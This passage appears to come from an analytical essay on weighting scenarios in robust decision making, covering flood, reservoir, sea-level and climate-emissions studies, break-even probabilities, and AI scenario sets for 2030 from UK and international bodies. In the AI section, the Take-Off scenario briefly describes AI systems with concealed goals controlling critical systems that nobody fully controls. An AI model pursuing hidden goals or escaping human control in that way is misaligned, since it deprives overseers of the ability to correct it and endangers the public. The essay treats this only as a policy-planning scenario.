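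The policy that ranked first with the even spread stayed first in only two of the five areas. In areas 4 and 5, the preferred policy depends on how strong the engineers think the levees are. Strengthening levees scores badly there because when an upstream levee holds, more water flows down the river.

Area 2 should worry defenders of the even spread most. Strengthening comes first there only because the original runs spread the breach levels over the full two metres. A planner who chose that spread to avoid making assumptions about the levees would have picked a policy that does not come first under any of the fifteen alternatives.

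Ciullo and colleagues chose the fifteen distributions for simplicity and recommend that real studies ask experts for them, so the table can't show which policy is right for any area. Reweighting also works poorly if few of the original runs fall where the new distribution is concentrated. For a single levee, switching from the even spread to one of the alternatives leaves 4,500 runs with about as much information as 2,400. Reweighting ten levees at once would leave the equivalent of about eight runs. To study large changes in several inputs, an analyst would have to run the model again.

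### Ranges and connections between inputs

Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, repeated the analysis for a reservoir system in Ethiopia under four sets of assumptions. They drew the climate inputs from a uniform distribution, a bell-shaped one, and wider versions of both, and varied two economic inputs in a similar way. They scored the reservoirs' irrigation and financial return by regret and by whether they met a threshold. The wider distributions lowered the robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could change which conditions the analysts identified as dangerous.

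As with Doss-Gollin's dike, the share of scenarios in which a policy passes can change with the scenarios sampled, even though the policy still fails at the same point. A reservoir can therefore score lower without being less safe.

Reis and Shortridge recommend wide, even distributions for exploring possible futures. This helps analysts find failures, because a failure shows up only if they run a scenario that causes it. It gives less support for choosing a reservoir by the share of scenarios it passes. An analyst might include a 40 per cent drop in rainfall to see what it would do, but the score would then give that drop the same weight as no change in rainfall.

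Sampling each input evenly also involves an assumption about how the inputs relate. Suppose a town runs short of water only if river flow is low and demand is high, and each happens in half of the futures. If the analyst varies them independently, the town runs short in a quarter of futures. If dry years also make people use more water, so that low flow and high demand always occur together, it runs short in half, even though each input has the same range and spread in both samples.

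Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, examined this problem in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights holders compete for limited water. They built four sets of futures. One varied conditions around the recent historical record, another used climate projections, a third used reconstructions of the distant past, and the fourth sampled evenly across a range wide enough to include the other three.

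The ranking of water users by robustness differed between the sets of scenarios. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported in its summary of the study that the distribution of shortages and the choice of which factors to monitor could also vary starkly. This is strong evidence against treating the sample as neutral, but the study ranked users rather than policies. A change in which users are most exposed to drought may change whom a basin authority tries to help without changing which reservoir it should build.

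*Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, a 2020 post on the website of researchers who study deep uncertainty, says that analysts usually assume at first that futures are equally likely and judge their likelihood later, with stakeholders. On that description, the equal weights are temporary, but by the time anyone reconsiders them, they may already have shaped which dangers the analysts found and which policies they designed in response.

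In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) used a search algorithm to design robust ways of managing a reservoir in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. The designs differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios the algorithm used. A planner who later changed the scenario weights might therefore find that the search had not produced the best design for her new weights. Geressu and colleagues think this matters most when analysts or decision makers disagree about which climate scenarios deserve confidence.

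Some researchers add likelihoods after finding the failures. As Ciullo and colleagues describe it, Taner, Ray and Brown's 2019 method uses decision scaling to find the conditions that are critical for a decision, then estimates how likely those conditions are with a Bayesian belief network, a model that links uncertain factors through conditional probabilities. Shortridge and Zaitchik (2018) similarly used climate-model projections to estimate the probability of the dangerous regions identified in an RDM study. Both methods need extra modelling, which Ciullo and colleagues wanted to avoid by reweighting. But both methods also separate the search for failures from the judgement about likelihood, so a reader can accept one and dispute the other.

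### The emissions scenarios of 2000

A water board can ask its analysts to try different weights, but most readers of published scenarios have to decide for themselves how seriously to take each one. Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether to help them by assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published forty scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. They belonged to four families, each built around a different story about population, economic growth and technology. None of the scenarios included new policies to limit climate change. The report did not assign them probabilities, and the IPCC told readers to consider the main groups of scenarios "equally sound". In 2001 the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990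 to 2100.

That year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments can't judge how serious a risk is if they know only that warming could be anywhere in that range. He warned that non-experts would then make their own guesses about how likely each amount of warming was. He also pointed out that treating scenarios as equally likely would not make all amounts of warming equally likely, because warming also depends on how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

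Three emissions scenarios and three climate models make nine combinations. If each step up in either scenario or model adds one degree of warming, one combination gives the least warming, one gives the most, and three give the amount in the middle. An analyst who weights all nine equally therefore treats the middle amount as three times as likely as either extreme, even though she expressed no preference among the scenarios or the models.

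Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Nature* that probability in the natural sciences relies on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. The twenty-first century can't be repeated in this way. They also argued that social and economic developments depend on one another, so an analyst can't assign separate probabilities to population, income and technology and then combine them freely. They feared that the exercise would replace real uncertainty with a spurious expert consensus.

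Their point about repetition only rules out probabilities that are frequencies. Schneider was asking for degrees of belief, which people routinely hold about events that will happen once. Their point about interdependence is more serious, and Quinn and colleagues later found the same problem in water models. Interdependence is a reason not to give each input its own independent distribution, but experts could still judge how likely the future is to fall within a range around each complete scenario. They would need a range because no scenario will come true in every detail.

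In a 2001 paper in *Science*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper assigned probabilities to the emissions scenarios by weighting them equally. They combined these with probability distributions for the climate's response and other physical uncertainties, and calculated a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming if governments adopted no climate policies. They concluded that the extremes of the IPCC's range were very unlikely.

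Their calculation gave policymakers a usable result and made the assumption open to inspection. But the IPCC had not chosen its forty scenarios to be equally likely. Seventeen belonged to a family called A1 and only six to one called A2. Giving every scenario the same weight makes A1 nearly three times as likely as A2, while giving every family the same weight makes them equally likely. The number of scenarios in a family depended partly on how many versions of its story the modelling teams chose to produce, which is not evidence about population growth or energy prices.

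### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

Some readers made a different mistake with the next generation of climate scenarios. Climate modellers adopted four representative concentration pathways (RCPs), named after the energy, in watts per square metre, that human influence would add to the climate system by 2100. The emissions in the highest pathway, RCP8.5, were based on a world with a large population, slow technological progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy.

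It was useful to researchers partly because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation. But many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as though it were the future to expect without new action. Wigley and Raper had assigned equal probabilities to scenarios that came without likelihoods, whereas these studies and reports used a single scenario from the top of the range as a forecast.

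In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers should stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. They wrote that reaching its emissions would generally require coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century, although clean energy was becoming cheaper. They thought existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C. They also wanted researchers to give decision makers some idea of how likely the different scenarios are.

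Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5, and argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match was partly a coincidence, because fossil fuel emissions had been lower than in RCP8.5 and higher estimates of land-use emissions had made up the difference. The close match over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100, since RCP8.5 gets its very high emissions later in the century from coal and other fossil fuels.

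The disagreement was even wider among people who stated numbers. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus used forecasts of economic growth to estimate a greater than 35 per cent chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. This disagreement supports the worry that explicit probabilities can look more authoritative than they are. Stating them also makes the disagreement easier to examine, because a critic can ask whether faster growth would still lead to so much coal use once the alternatives are cheaper.

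Climate researchers now largely accept Hausfather and Peters's argument about emissions. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science described the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 as low, given recent developments in energy. In 2025, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues set out scenarios for the next international round of climate-model comparisons. They called the emission levels in RCP8.5's successor implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends, and proposed a lower top scenario.

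The many studies that used RCP8.5 can still be useful, because engineers can use an extreme pathway to learn when a sea wall fails, and natural feedbacks could cause severe warming even if emissions are lower. But a score that combines the pathways is harder to defend. If a sea wall holds under the three lower pathways and fails under RCP8.5, its pass share is 75 per cent, and a city that requires 80 per cent would reject it. If the city gave RCP8.5 a probability of one in twenty and divided the rest among the other three, the wall would score 95 per cent and the city would accept it.

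## Working out which probabilities would change the decision

The city's sea wall fails only under RCP8.5, so it meets the 80 per cent standard as long as that pathway has a probability of no more than 20 per cent. This 20 per cent is the break-even probability, the probability of a future, or group of futures, at which the preferred choice changes. The city therefore doesn't have to settle on one in twenty, or any other exact figure, for RCP8.5. An engineer who would say 2 per cent and one who would say 15 per cent can both accept the wall.

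An analyst who works this way doesn't hide weights, because she leaves them open and asks which ones would change the decision. But she can no longer claim that planners can choose without any probabilities. The city still has to judge how likely RCP8.5 is, but only whether its probability is above or below one in five.

### Break-even probabilities for three policies

In the five-future example, policy A pays 15 points more than B in each of F1 to F4 and 35 points less in F5. If p is the probability of F5, A's expected lead over B is

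15(1 − p) − 35p = 15 − 50p.

A is therefore better than B if F5 has a probability below 30 per cent. This threshold is the same however the remaining probability is divided among the other four futures, because A leads B by the same amount in each.

Listing F5 six times doesn't change this threshold. The six copies share whatever probability F5 has, and A is still preferred only if their total is below 30 per cent. Adding a fourth policy doesn't change the threshold either, whereas under minimax regret, adding a policy that loses could change how the others rank.

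Comparing A with C takes two numbers. C pays 30 points more in F1 and F2, and A pays 20 points more in F3 and F4, but C is ahead by 20 again in F5. So A is better only if

20 × P(F3 or F4) > 30 × P(F1 or F2) + 20 × P(F5).

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to P(F1 or F2) < 0.4 − 0.8 × P(F5). This inequality and the comparisons involving B together give the best policy for any pair of probabilities.

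| P(F5) | Break-even P(F1 or F2) | Best policy below it | Best policy above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | A | C |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | A | C |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | A | C |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | A and B tie | C |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | B | C |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | B | C |

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of F5 between 5 and 15 per cent, and that of F1 or F2 between 10 and 25 per cent. Even at the least favourable value for F5, the break-even probability for F1 or F2 is 28 per cent, which is above the top of its range, so A is best throughout. The planner does not need maximin expected utility or any other rule for ranges of probabilities.

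Mistakes close to the threshold also do little harm. If F5 has a probability of 32 per cent and the planner wrongly thinks it is 28, she chooses A and loses one expected point. If the true figure is 90 per cent, she loses 30 points by making the same choice.

The thresholds depend on how she values the results. If she thinks ending up with 10 points in F5 would be as bad as losing 40, A's shortfall against B in that future grows from 35 points to 85, and the break-even probability drops from 30 per cent to 15. So two people who agree on the probability of F5 may still disagree about A.

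### Robalino and Lempert's map of two probabilities

RDM analysts have used this approach from early on. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) wrote that the choice between carbon taxes and subsidies should depend on likelihoods that are very uncertain. They therefore asked which likelihoods would lead a decision maker to prefer one policy to the other. In 2025, Lempert was still using the same policy choice to demonstrate RDM.

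Their model has more than forty inputs. They kept only combinations that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995, and in which no new technology grew from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than twenty years. The 1,611 combinations they found imply future annual emissions ranging from about one billion tonnes to more than thirty billion.

They did not rank the policies by counting successes among the 1,611. They used those runs to find out which inputs best predicted whether low-emission technologies would have more than a fifth of the market in 2045. Four stood out:

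- how much costs fall as more people use a technology
- how much people learn from earlier users
- how widely preferences differ
- how strongly people dislike risk

Robalino and Lempert added the damage from climate change as a fifth input and compared the policies on a grid of values for all five.

The carbon tax starts at $100 a ton, rises by 5 per cent a year, and returns to $100 if the world economy shrinks. The subsidy starts at 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently once that technology has half the market, or after fifteen years if its market share has not reached a fifth. Robalino and Lempert judged each policy by the present value of economic output up to 2045.

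To draw a map, they had to reduce five inputs to two probabilities. They combined the four economic inputs into an index with six levels. At the lowest level, all four were at their minimum, which is close to the textbook economy in which a tax alone is the most efficient policy. The fifth input, climate damage, had three levels. They then varied the probability of the textbook economy and the probability of low damage, and marked where each policy had the higher expected output.

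The tax alone does better in the corner of the map where the economy is likely to behave as textbooks describe and damage is likely to be low. The combined policy does better everywhere else. Robalino and Lempert concluded that policymakers would prefer the combination if they saw only about a one-in-three chance that early adoption has important wider benefits.

This result is useful for a divided committee, because a member who thinks those benefits have a 40 per cent chance of being important should choose the same policy as one who puts the chance at 90 per cent. But the map fixes some of the weights. Robalino and Lempert divided the probability left over from the textbook economy equally among the other five levels of the index, and they treated the two higher levels of damage in the same way. If small departures from the textbook are much more likely than large ones, the threshold may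 be higher than one in three.

The index also moves all four economic inputs together, so an economy where costs fall quickly but people learn nothing from one another does not appear on the map. Robalino and Lempert partly made up for this by searching about 5,000 points across the full range of inputs for cases where the tax alone does better. Apart from the cases already on their grid, they found such cases only where there was no learning, where there was little learning and everyone had the same preferences, or where the cost of energy had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to tell which policy was better.

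They called a policy robust if it has low expected regret over "most regions of the probability space". The word "most" raises the same problem as Starr's criterion, but a reader can use the map without this definition by deciding where her own opinion falls on it.

The map also leaves out the policy of using only the subsidy. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that each of the three policies would probably be best under some probabilities that the evidence permits. That is doubtful for the subsidy alone, because Robalino and Lempert found no cases in which it was a viable response.

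Robalino and Lempert were cautious about drawing policy conclusions from the map. They could compare falling costs with real data. They found that if people have varied preferences and dislike risk, the subsidy is justified when costs fall at about one sixth of the rate estimated for gas turbines. But they thought their model of how people learn about technologies almost certainly represented real networks poorly. It is hard to say which side of a threshold the evidence supports if the quantity doesn't correspond to anything people have measured.

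### Scenario discovery

Robalino and Lempert used statistics and economic theory to help choose their two groups of futures. Later RDM studies often use an algorithm that searches for a region of the inputs containing most of a policy's failures and few of its successes.

The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with a box around all the runs and cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in the box. It then repeats the step, and the analyst picks one of the resulting boxes. Two scores help her choose:

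coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

density = failures inside the region / all futures inside the region

A region with low coverage misses many of the ways the policy can fail, while one with low density includes many futures in which nothing goes wrong. Improving one score usually worsens the other. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, uses an example with 882 runs, 89 of which are of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage 51 per cent. The box also limits six inputs at once, which makes it hard to describe to anyone who has to decide how likely it is.

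Coverage and density are both fractions of the sampled futures, so they depend on how the analyst drew the sample. Suppose a reservoir fails in 5 per cent of futures where rainfall drops by less than 20 per cent, in 60 per cent of those where it drops by 20 to 30 per cent, and in all of those where it drops by more than 30 per cent. Three analysts each run 100 futures and consider the region where rainfall drops by at least 20 per cent.

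| Sample | Drop under 20% | Drop of 20–30% | Drop over 30% | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mild | 80 runs, 4 fail | 20 runs, 12 fail | none | 12/16 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Mixed | 80 runs, 4 fail | 10 runs, 6 fail | 10 runs, 10 fail | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Many extremes | 40 runs, 2 fail | 10 runs, 6 fail | 50 runs, 50 fail | 56/58 = 97% | 56/60 = 93% |

The reservoir is the same in every row. If the sampled futures are equally likely, density is the probability that the reservoir fails given that the future lies in the region, and coverage is the probability that the future lies in the region given that the reservoir fails. Otherwise, density and coverage only describe the sample, as does the share of sampled futures in which the reservoir passes.

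The sample can also affect where the analyst draws the boundary. With the mixed sample, moving the boundary from 20 to 30 per cent raises density to 100 per cent but cuts coverage to 50 per cent. With the sample containing many extremes, the same move leaves coverage at 86 per cent, so the third analyst may well prefer the narrower region. She might then tell the water board to worry about drops of more than 30 per cent, although the reservoir also fails in six out of ten futures with a drop of 20 to 30 per cent.

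The critics' objection is weaker here than it was against the pass share, because coverage and density don't rank policies and the analyst can find the region before judging how probable it is.

### Whether to protect a port terminal

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) used scenario discovery to find a break-even probability for the Port of Los Angeles. When the port next upgrades a container terminal, it could pay an extra 1 per cent of the cost to protect the terminal from any plausible rise in sea level. If it doesn't, frequent flooding might force it to rebuild early.

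Sriver and colleagues treated five inputs as deeply uncertain. Two described a possible sudden acceleration in sea-level rise from melting ice, and the others were the size of storm surges, the lifetime of the terminal and how much flooding the port would tolerate. They ran 500 combinations, and protection paid for itself in 173 of them. Three conditions define the region they found: an early and rapid acceleration, a terminal that lasts more than 50 years, and a marked increase in storm surges. The region contains 113 of the 500 cases, and protection paid for itself in 109 of those, so its density is 96 per cent and its coverage (109 of 173) is 63 per cent.

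They then found the smallest probability P of this region for which

P × (average saving inside) + (1 − P) × (average saving outside) ≥ 0.

The saving is negative where protection costs more than it prevents. The break-even probability came to about 7 per cent.

Simple scores would have led the port to conflicting conclusions. Protection's pass share is only 35 per cent, which looks like a reason to reject it. But the region makes up 23 per cent of the sample, well above 7 per cent, so the average saving over all 500 cases is positive and the Laplace rule would favour protection. Sriver and colleagues didn't rely on either figure, because they had designed the sample to explore possible results. They wrote that it "makes no statement about the relative likelihood" of the cases.

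Sriver and colleagues looked instead for evidence about the three conditions. The condition on melting ice implies a total rise of about two metres by 2100. Using two published assessments, they put its probability at 14 to 16 per cent. If the other two conditions are equally likely, each would need a probability of about two thirds to bring the whole region up to 7 per cent. But the port had never kept a terminal for more than 50 years, and the required increase in surges was at the high end of what the evidence supported. They concluded that the port could reasonably decline to pay for protection. In an extended analysis of four facilities, they found one where protection might be worthwhile.

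They also ran a conventional analysis with a probability distribution for almost every input. It put the chance that protection would pay for itself at 16 per cent at most, even for a terminal that lasts 100 years, and led to a similar recommendation. The break-even method did not need a full set of distributions, and anyone who disagrees with its recommendation can see which of the three conditions to dispute.

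The calculation does have hidden weights, because Sriver and colleagues gave each case inside the region equal weight when they averaged the savings, and did the same for the cases outside it. They acknowledged this and considered which way it would bias the result. In a few cases protection saved up to twenty times its cost. If those cases are less likely than the ones with small savings, the true threshold is above 7 per cent and the argument against paying for protection is stronger.

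Another assumption could have the opposite effect. They calculated the region's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its three conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. If the ice condition has a probability of 15 per cent and the other two 50 per cent each, the product is under 4 per cent. But if rapid melting always came with larger surges, perhaps because warming caused both, the region would have a probability of 7.5 per cent and protection would be worth buying.

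### When there are too many probabilities

For any two policies and n futures, the first is better if

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ > 0,

where d is its lead over the second policy in each future. A planner needs to know only whether this sum is positive, which is much less than a full distribution. But with 500 futures the sum still contains 500 probabilities, and nobody can form an opinion about each of them. Analysts therefore put futures into groups and ask about the probability of a group.

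Grouping is harmless when the lead is the same throughout a group, as it was for A over B in F1 to F4. Otherwise the analyst needs weights within the group. Suppose protecting a terminal loses one point outside a dangerous region and gains either 2 or 20 points inside it. If the two gains are equally likely, the average gain is 11 and the break-even probability of the region is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If the smaller gain is nine times as likely as the larger, the average gain is 3.8 and the break-even probability is about 21 per cent.

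The planner can avoid choosing these weights by calculating the threshold for the most and least favourable cases in the region. If every future in the region gained 20 points, the threshold would be about 5 per cent, and if every one gained 2 points, it would be 33 per cent. She can reject protection if she thinks the region is less likely than 5 per cent, and buy it if she thinks the region is more likely than 33 per cent, without weighting the futures inside it. Between those figures, the weights matter and she has to defend them. Splitting the region into two smaller ones would narrow the gap, but she would then have to judge two probabilities instead of one.

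The work grows quickly as analysts add policies and uncertain inputs. Ten policies make 45 pairs, each with its own condition. A map on paper can show only two probabilities, and Robalino and Lempert fit five inputs onto theirs only by tying four of them together. When a decision depends on many quantities, a full probabilistic model may be easier to check than a long list of thresholds, even if people distrust some of its inputs.

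Someone also has to judge which side of the threshold the evidence supports, and experts may do this badly. Sriver and colleagues point out that experts tend to be overconfident, and that even physicists' past estimates of the speed of light show this. An expert who gives too narrow a range may put all of it on one side of the threshold when the evidence justifies a range that includes both sides.

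If the range includes probabilities that favour each policy, the method can't choose between them, but it can show how much a wrong choice could lose. Suppose a planner can say only that the probability of F5 is between 20 and 50 per cent. At 20 per cent A is better than B by 5 points, and at 50 per cent B is better by 10. She could pay for research to narrow the range, or choose B because she could lose more by wrongly choosing A.

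## AI scenario sets published without likelihoods

A planner who uses break-even probabilities needs at least a rough idea of whether the evidence puts a probability above or below the threshold. Official scenarios of AI progress often do little to help her form one. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The office says that estimating how likely each one is falls outside the report's scope, but it hopes departments across government will use the five as a shared baseline for long-term plans.

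A department that tests two policies against the five scenarios will notice which policy works in more of them. What the department can conclude from that depends on how the five scenarios were chosen.

### How the Government Office for Science built its set

The Office built its first set in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It started with five factors that seemed important and hard to predict: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each factor, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other, discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

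The cut from 32 to 13 was partly a judgement about likelihood, but the vote was not, because an expert could vote for a scenario she thought very unlikely if it would show policymakers something the others didn't. Similarly, a photographer who picks five adults to show how much height varies will probably include someone over two metres tall, even though far fewer than a fifth of adults are that tall.

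For the 2026 edition, the Office made job losses a separate sixth factor, scored each factor from 1 to 5 and rewrote all the scenarios. The five scenarios now fall under three trajectories, in which progress in AI capabilities slows, continues or takes off.

| Trajectory | Best AI systems by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption and job losses; most harms contained |
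| Slows | Same | Open Frontier | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best; considerable job losses and widespread misuse |
| Continues | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks and many new jobs |
| Continues | Same | Transformation Economy | Widespread job losses, with profits flowing largely overseas |
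| Takes off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Widespread job losses; AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems |

The Office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a sensible reason to include it, but not evidence that the economy will boom. Even the lowest capability score in the set describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so testing a policy against the five scenarios doesn't show how it would perform if AI progress stopped completely.

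The Office doesn't rate how likely the scenarios are, but it makes forecasts that bear on them. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. A reader who accepts the forecast should think Open Frontier less likely than its place among the five scenarios suggests. The Office also expects rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". If "most" refers to the five scenarios, the phrase only describes the set, but a minister will probably take it to mean that rapid adoption is likely.

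### Sets from other institutions

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a similar exercise, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has two variants. In the accelerating scenario, for example, one ends in artificial general intelligence and the other in superintelligence. The OECD says the work also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

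Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they think the uncertainty is too great, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four scenarios and that policymakers should consider the full range. This advice doesn't commit them to equal odds, since someone who gave a stall a 5 per cent probability and continued progress 60 per cent could also refuse to discount either.

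The two sets cover different ranges. In the OECD's lowest scenario, AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was in October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. A policy that works only if AI stalls would therefore pass in one of the OECD's four scenarios and in none of the British five. Leading models have improved since October 2025. Progress could still stall, but new evidence of this kind can't change the stall scenario's share of the OECD set, which stays at one quarter until someone revises the list.

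The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also presents five main scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The researchers started from the 512 possible sets of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. They discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They considered adding likelihoods but decided against it, because they wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

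One omission shows why counting the scenarios in such a set could mislead. The set leaves out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is reasonable when preparing for misuse. But if a government counted the scenarios in which a ban on downloadable models does more good than harm, the ban would tend to score well because the set contains no future in which the ban blocks useful models without preventing a disaster.

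The design of some scenario sets fixes the share of scenarios in which an outcome appears. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines different rates of AI progress with different levels of preparation among workers. If a set combines two rates of progress with two levels of preparation, half of its scenarios have fast AI progress, whatever the evidence about AI. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, prepared for the G7 countries, has four futures: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and artificial general intelligence. The most advanced kind of AI therefore appears in a quarter of them.

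Other institutions do give probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for European decision-makers, gives AI progress over the next 36 months a 5 per cent chance of reaching a plateau, a 50 per cent chance of continuing at its recent pace and a 45 per cent chance of accelerating. The Institute recommends 19 "no-regret" measures in all three cases and 12 others only if progress continues or accelerates. In an earlier workshop, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked forecasters about related events. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus and FLI warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

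### Two policies and five scenarios

Suppose a British government department has to choose between two policies for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Policy P is a modest retraining programme. It works well enough in the Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Augmented Growth scenarios, where most people who lose a job can find another. Policy Q is a large income-support scheme that is worth its cost only in the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios.

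P passes in three of the five scenarios and Q in two, so P has the higher pass share. But the department could just as reasonably weight the three trajectories equally and split each one's weight equally among its scenarios. P would then get one third from the slow trajectory and one sixth from Augmented Growth, while Q would get one sixth from Transformation Economy and one third from Take-Off, so they would tie at one half. If the Office had published three variants of Take-Off instead of one, Q would pass in four of the seven scenarios and P in three.

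| What gets equal weight | Weight on Take-Off | P passes | Q passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five scenarios | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| The three trajectories | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Seven scenarios, three of them variants of Take-Off | 43% | 43% | 57% |

The department learns nothing about AI or unemployment between the first row and the last. Authors often have good reasons to split a scenario. After experts commented on its drafts, the Centre for Future Generations gave its Arms Race scenario two endings, one in acute conflict and the other in a long standoff. It did this because the endings raise different policy questions, even though neither had become more likely.

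The department can avoid the problem by calculating a break-even probability. Let p be the probability of Take-Off, and suppose the other four scenarios are equally likely, at (1 − p)/4 each. Q is more likely to succeed than P if

p + (1 − p)/4 > 3(1 − p)/4,

which simplifies to p > 1/3, however many variants of Take-Off the set contains.

So far, the calculation treats every failure as equally bad. If Q fails in Slow Burn, the government has wasted money. If P fails in Take-Off, people may lose their jobs with little support while AI systems that nobody fully controls run critical services. Suppose the department considers a failure in Take-Off ten times as bad as any other. It should then compare expected losses, and Q is better if

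3(1 − p)/4 < (1 − p)/4 + 10p,

or p > 1/21, which is just under 5 per cent. More generally, if a failure in Take-Off is k times as bad as any other, the threshold is 1/(2k + 1).

When k is 2, the threshold is 20 per cent, which is the weight Take-Off has in a simple count of the five scenarios. A department that chooses P because it wins by three to two is therefore acting as if Take-Off had a probability of 20 per cent and failing there were less than twice as bad as wasting money in Slow Burn. Some ministers might accept the first assumption, but I doubt many would accept the second if they saw it written down.

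### Counting scenarios and giving them equal attention

The Government Office for Science says its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. They are also meant to stretch policymakers' assumptions. The five are therefore not rival outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, so passing in three of them doesn't give P a 60 per cent chance of success.

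This matters in practice because of when events happen in the scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the most disruptive systems arrive from 2029 onwards. A department might find that P works well in 2028 and fails two years later. It could start with P while preparing Q, and agree on the signs that would make it switch. The department could not judge how useful that option is from a count of scenarios or a single probability for each one.

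But if the scenarios aren't rival outcomes, the department has no clear reason to prefer P just because it does better in three of the five stories. The claim that they aren't rivals is also less convincing for the three trajectories than for the five stories. By the end of 2030, the best AI systems will either outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks or they won't, and people can reasonably disagree about how likely that is. Forecasters can give probabilities even to overlapping stories by estimating how likely the world is to resemble each one most.

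None of these institutions appears to rank AI policies by counting the scenarios in which they succeed. The Government Office for Science suggests that departments use its scenarios to see how a policy performs in different futures, test it against shocks, make contingency plans and look for early warnings. A busy department might still count the scenarios in which a policy succeeds, and the critics' objection would apply to that count, but it does not apply to the Office's own advice.

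The advice still leaves room for counting scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the earlier set, says that scenarios help policymakers identify "a resilient course of action" for a range of future conditions. If one policy works in all five scenarios, the department can call it resilient without weighting them. The appliedAI Institute's no-regret measures have this advantage, at least within its three projections. P and Q don't, so a department that asks which is more resilient may well count the scenarios in which each one works.

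A department can, however, give scenarios equal attention when looking for a policy's weaknesses without assuming they are equally likely. It could spend one morning on each of the five scenarios and find, for example, that P provides no way to reach people whose whole occupation disappears.

Likelihood matters again when officials can't fix everything. Suppose £100 million would make P work in either Transformation Economy or Take-Off, but not both. Giving the scenarios equal attention has helped the department find both weaknesses, but it doesn't help the department choose which one to fix, and splitting the money equally might fix neither.

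Of the organisations discussed here, only the Forecasting Research Institute compares policies numerically, and it uses forecasts instead of a count. For the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers asked economists and others to predict the effects of six policies, first given their overall expectations about AI and then assuming rapid progress. The economists predicted that, with rapid progress, retraining would raise the share of American adults in the labour force by about one percentage point by 2030, while a universal basic income would lower it. These results don't apply directly to P and Q, whose pass marks are invented, and labour force participation is a poor measure of income support. But readers can see which effects the economists expected and dispute them.

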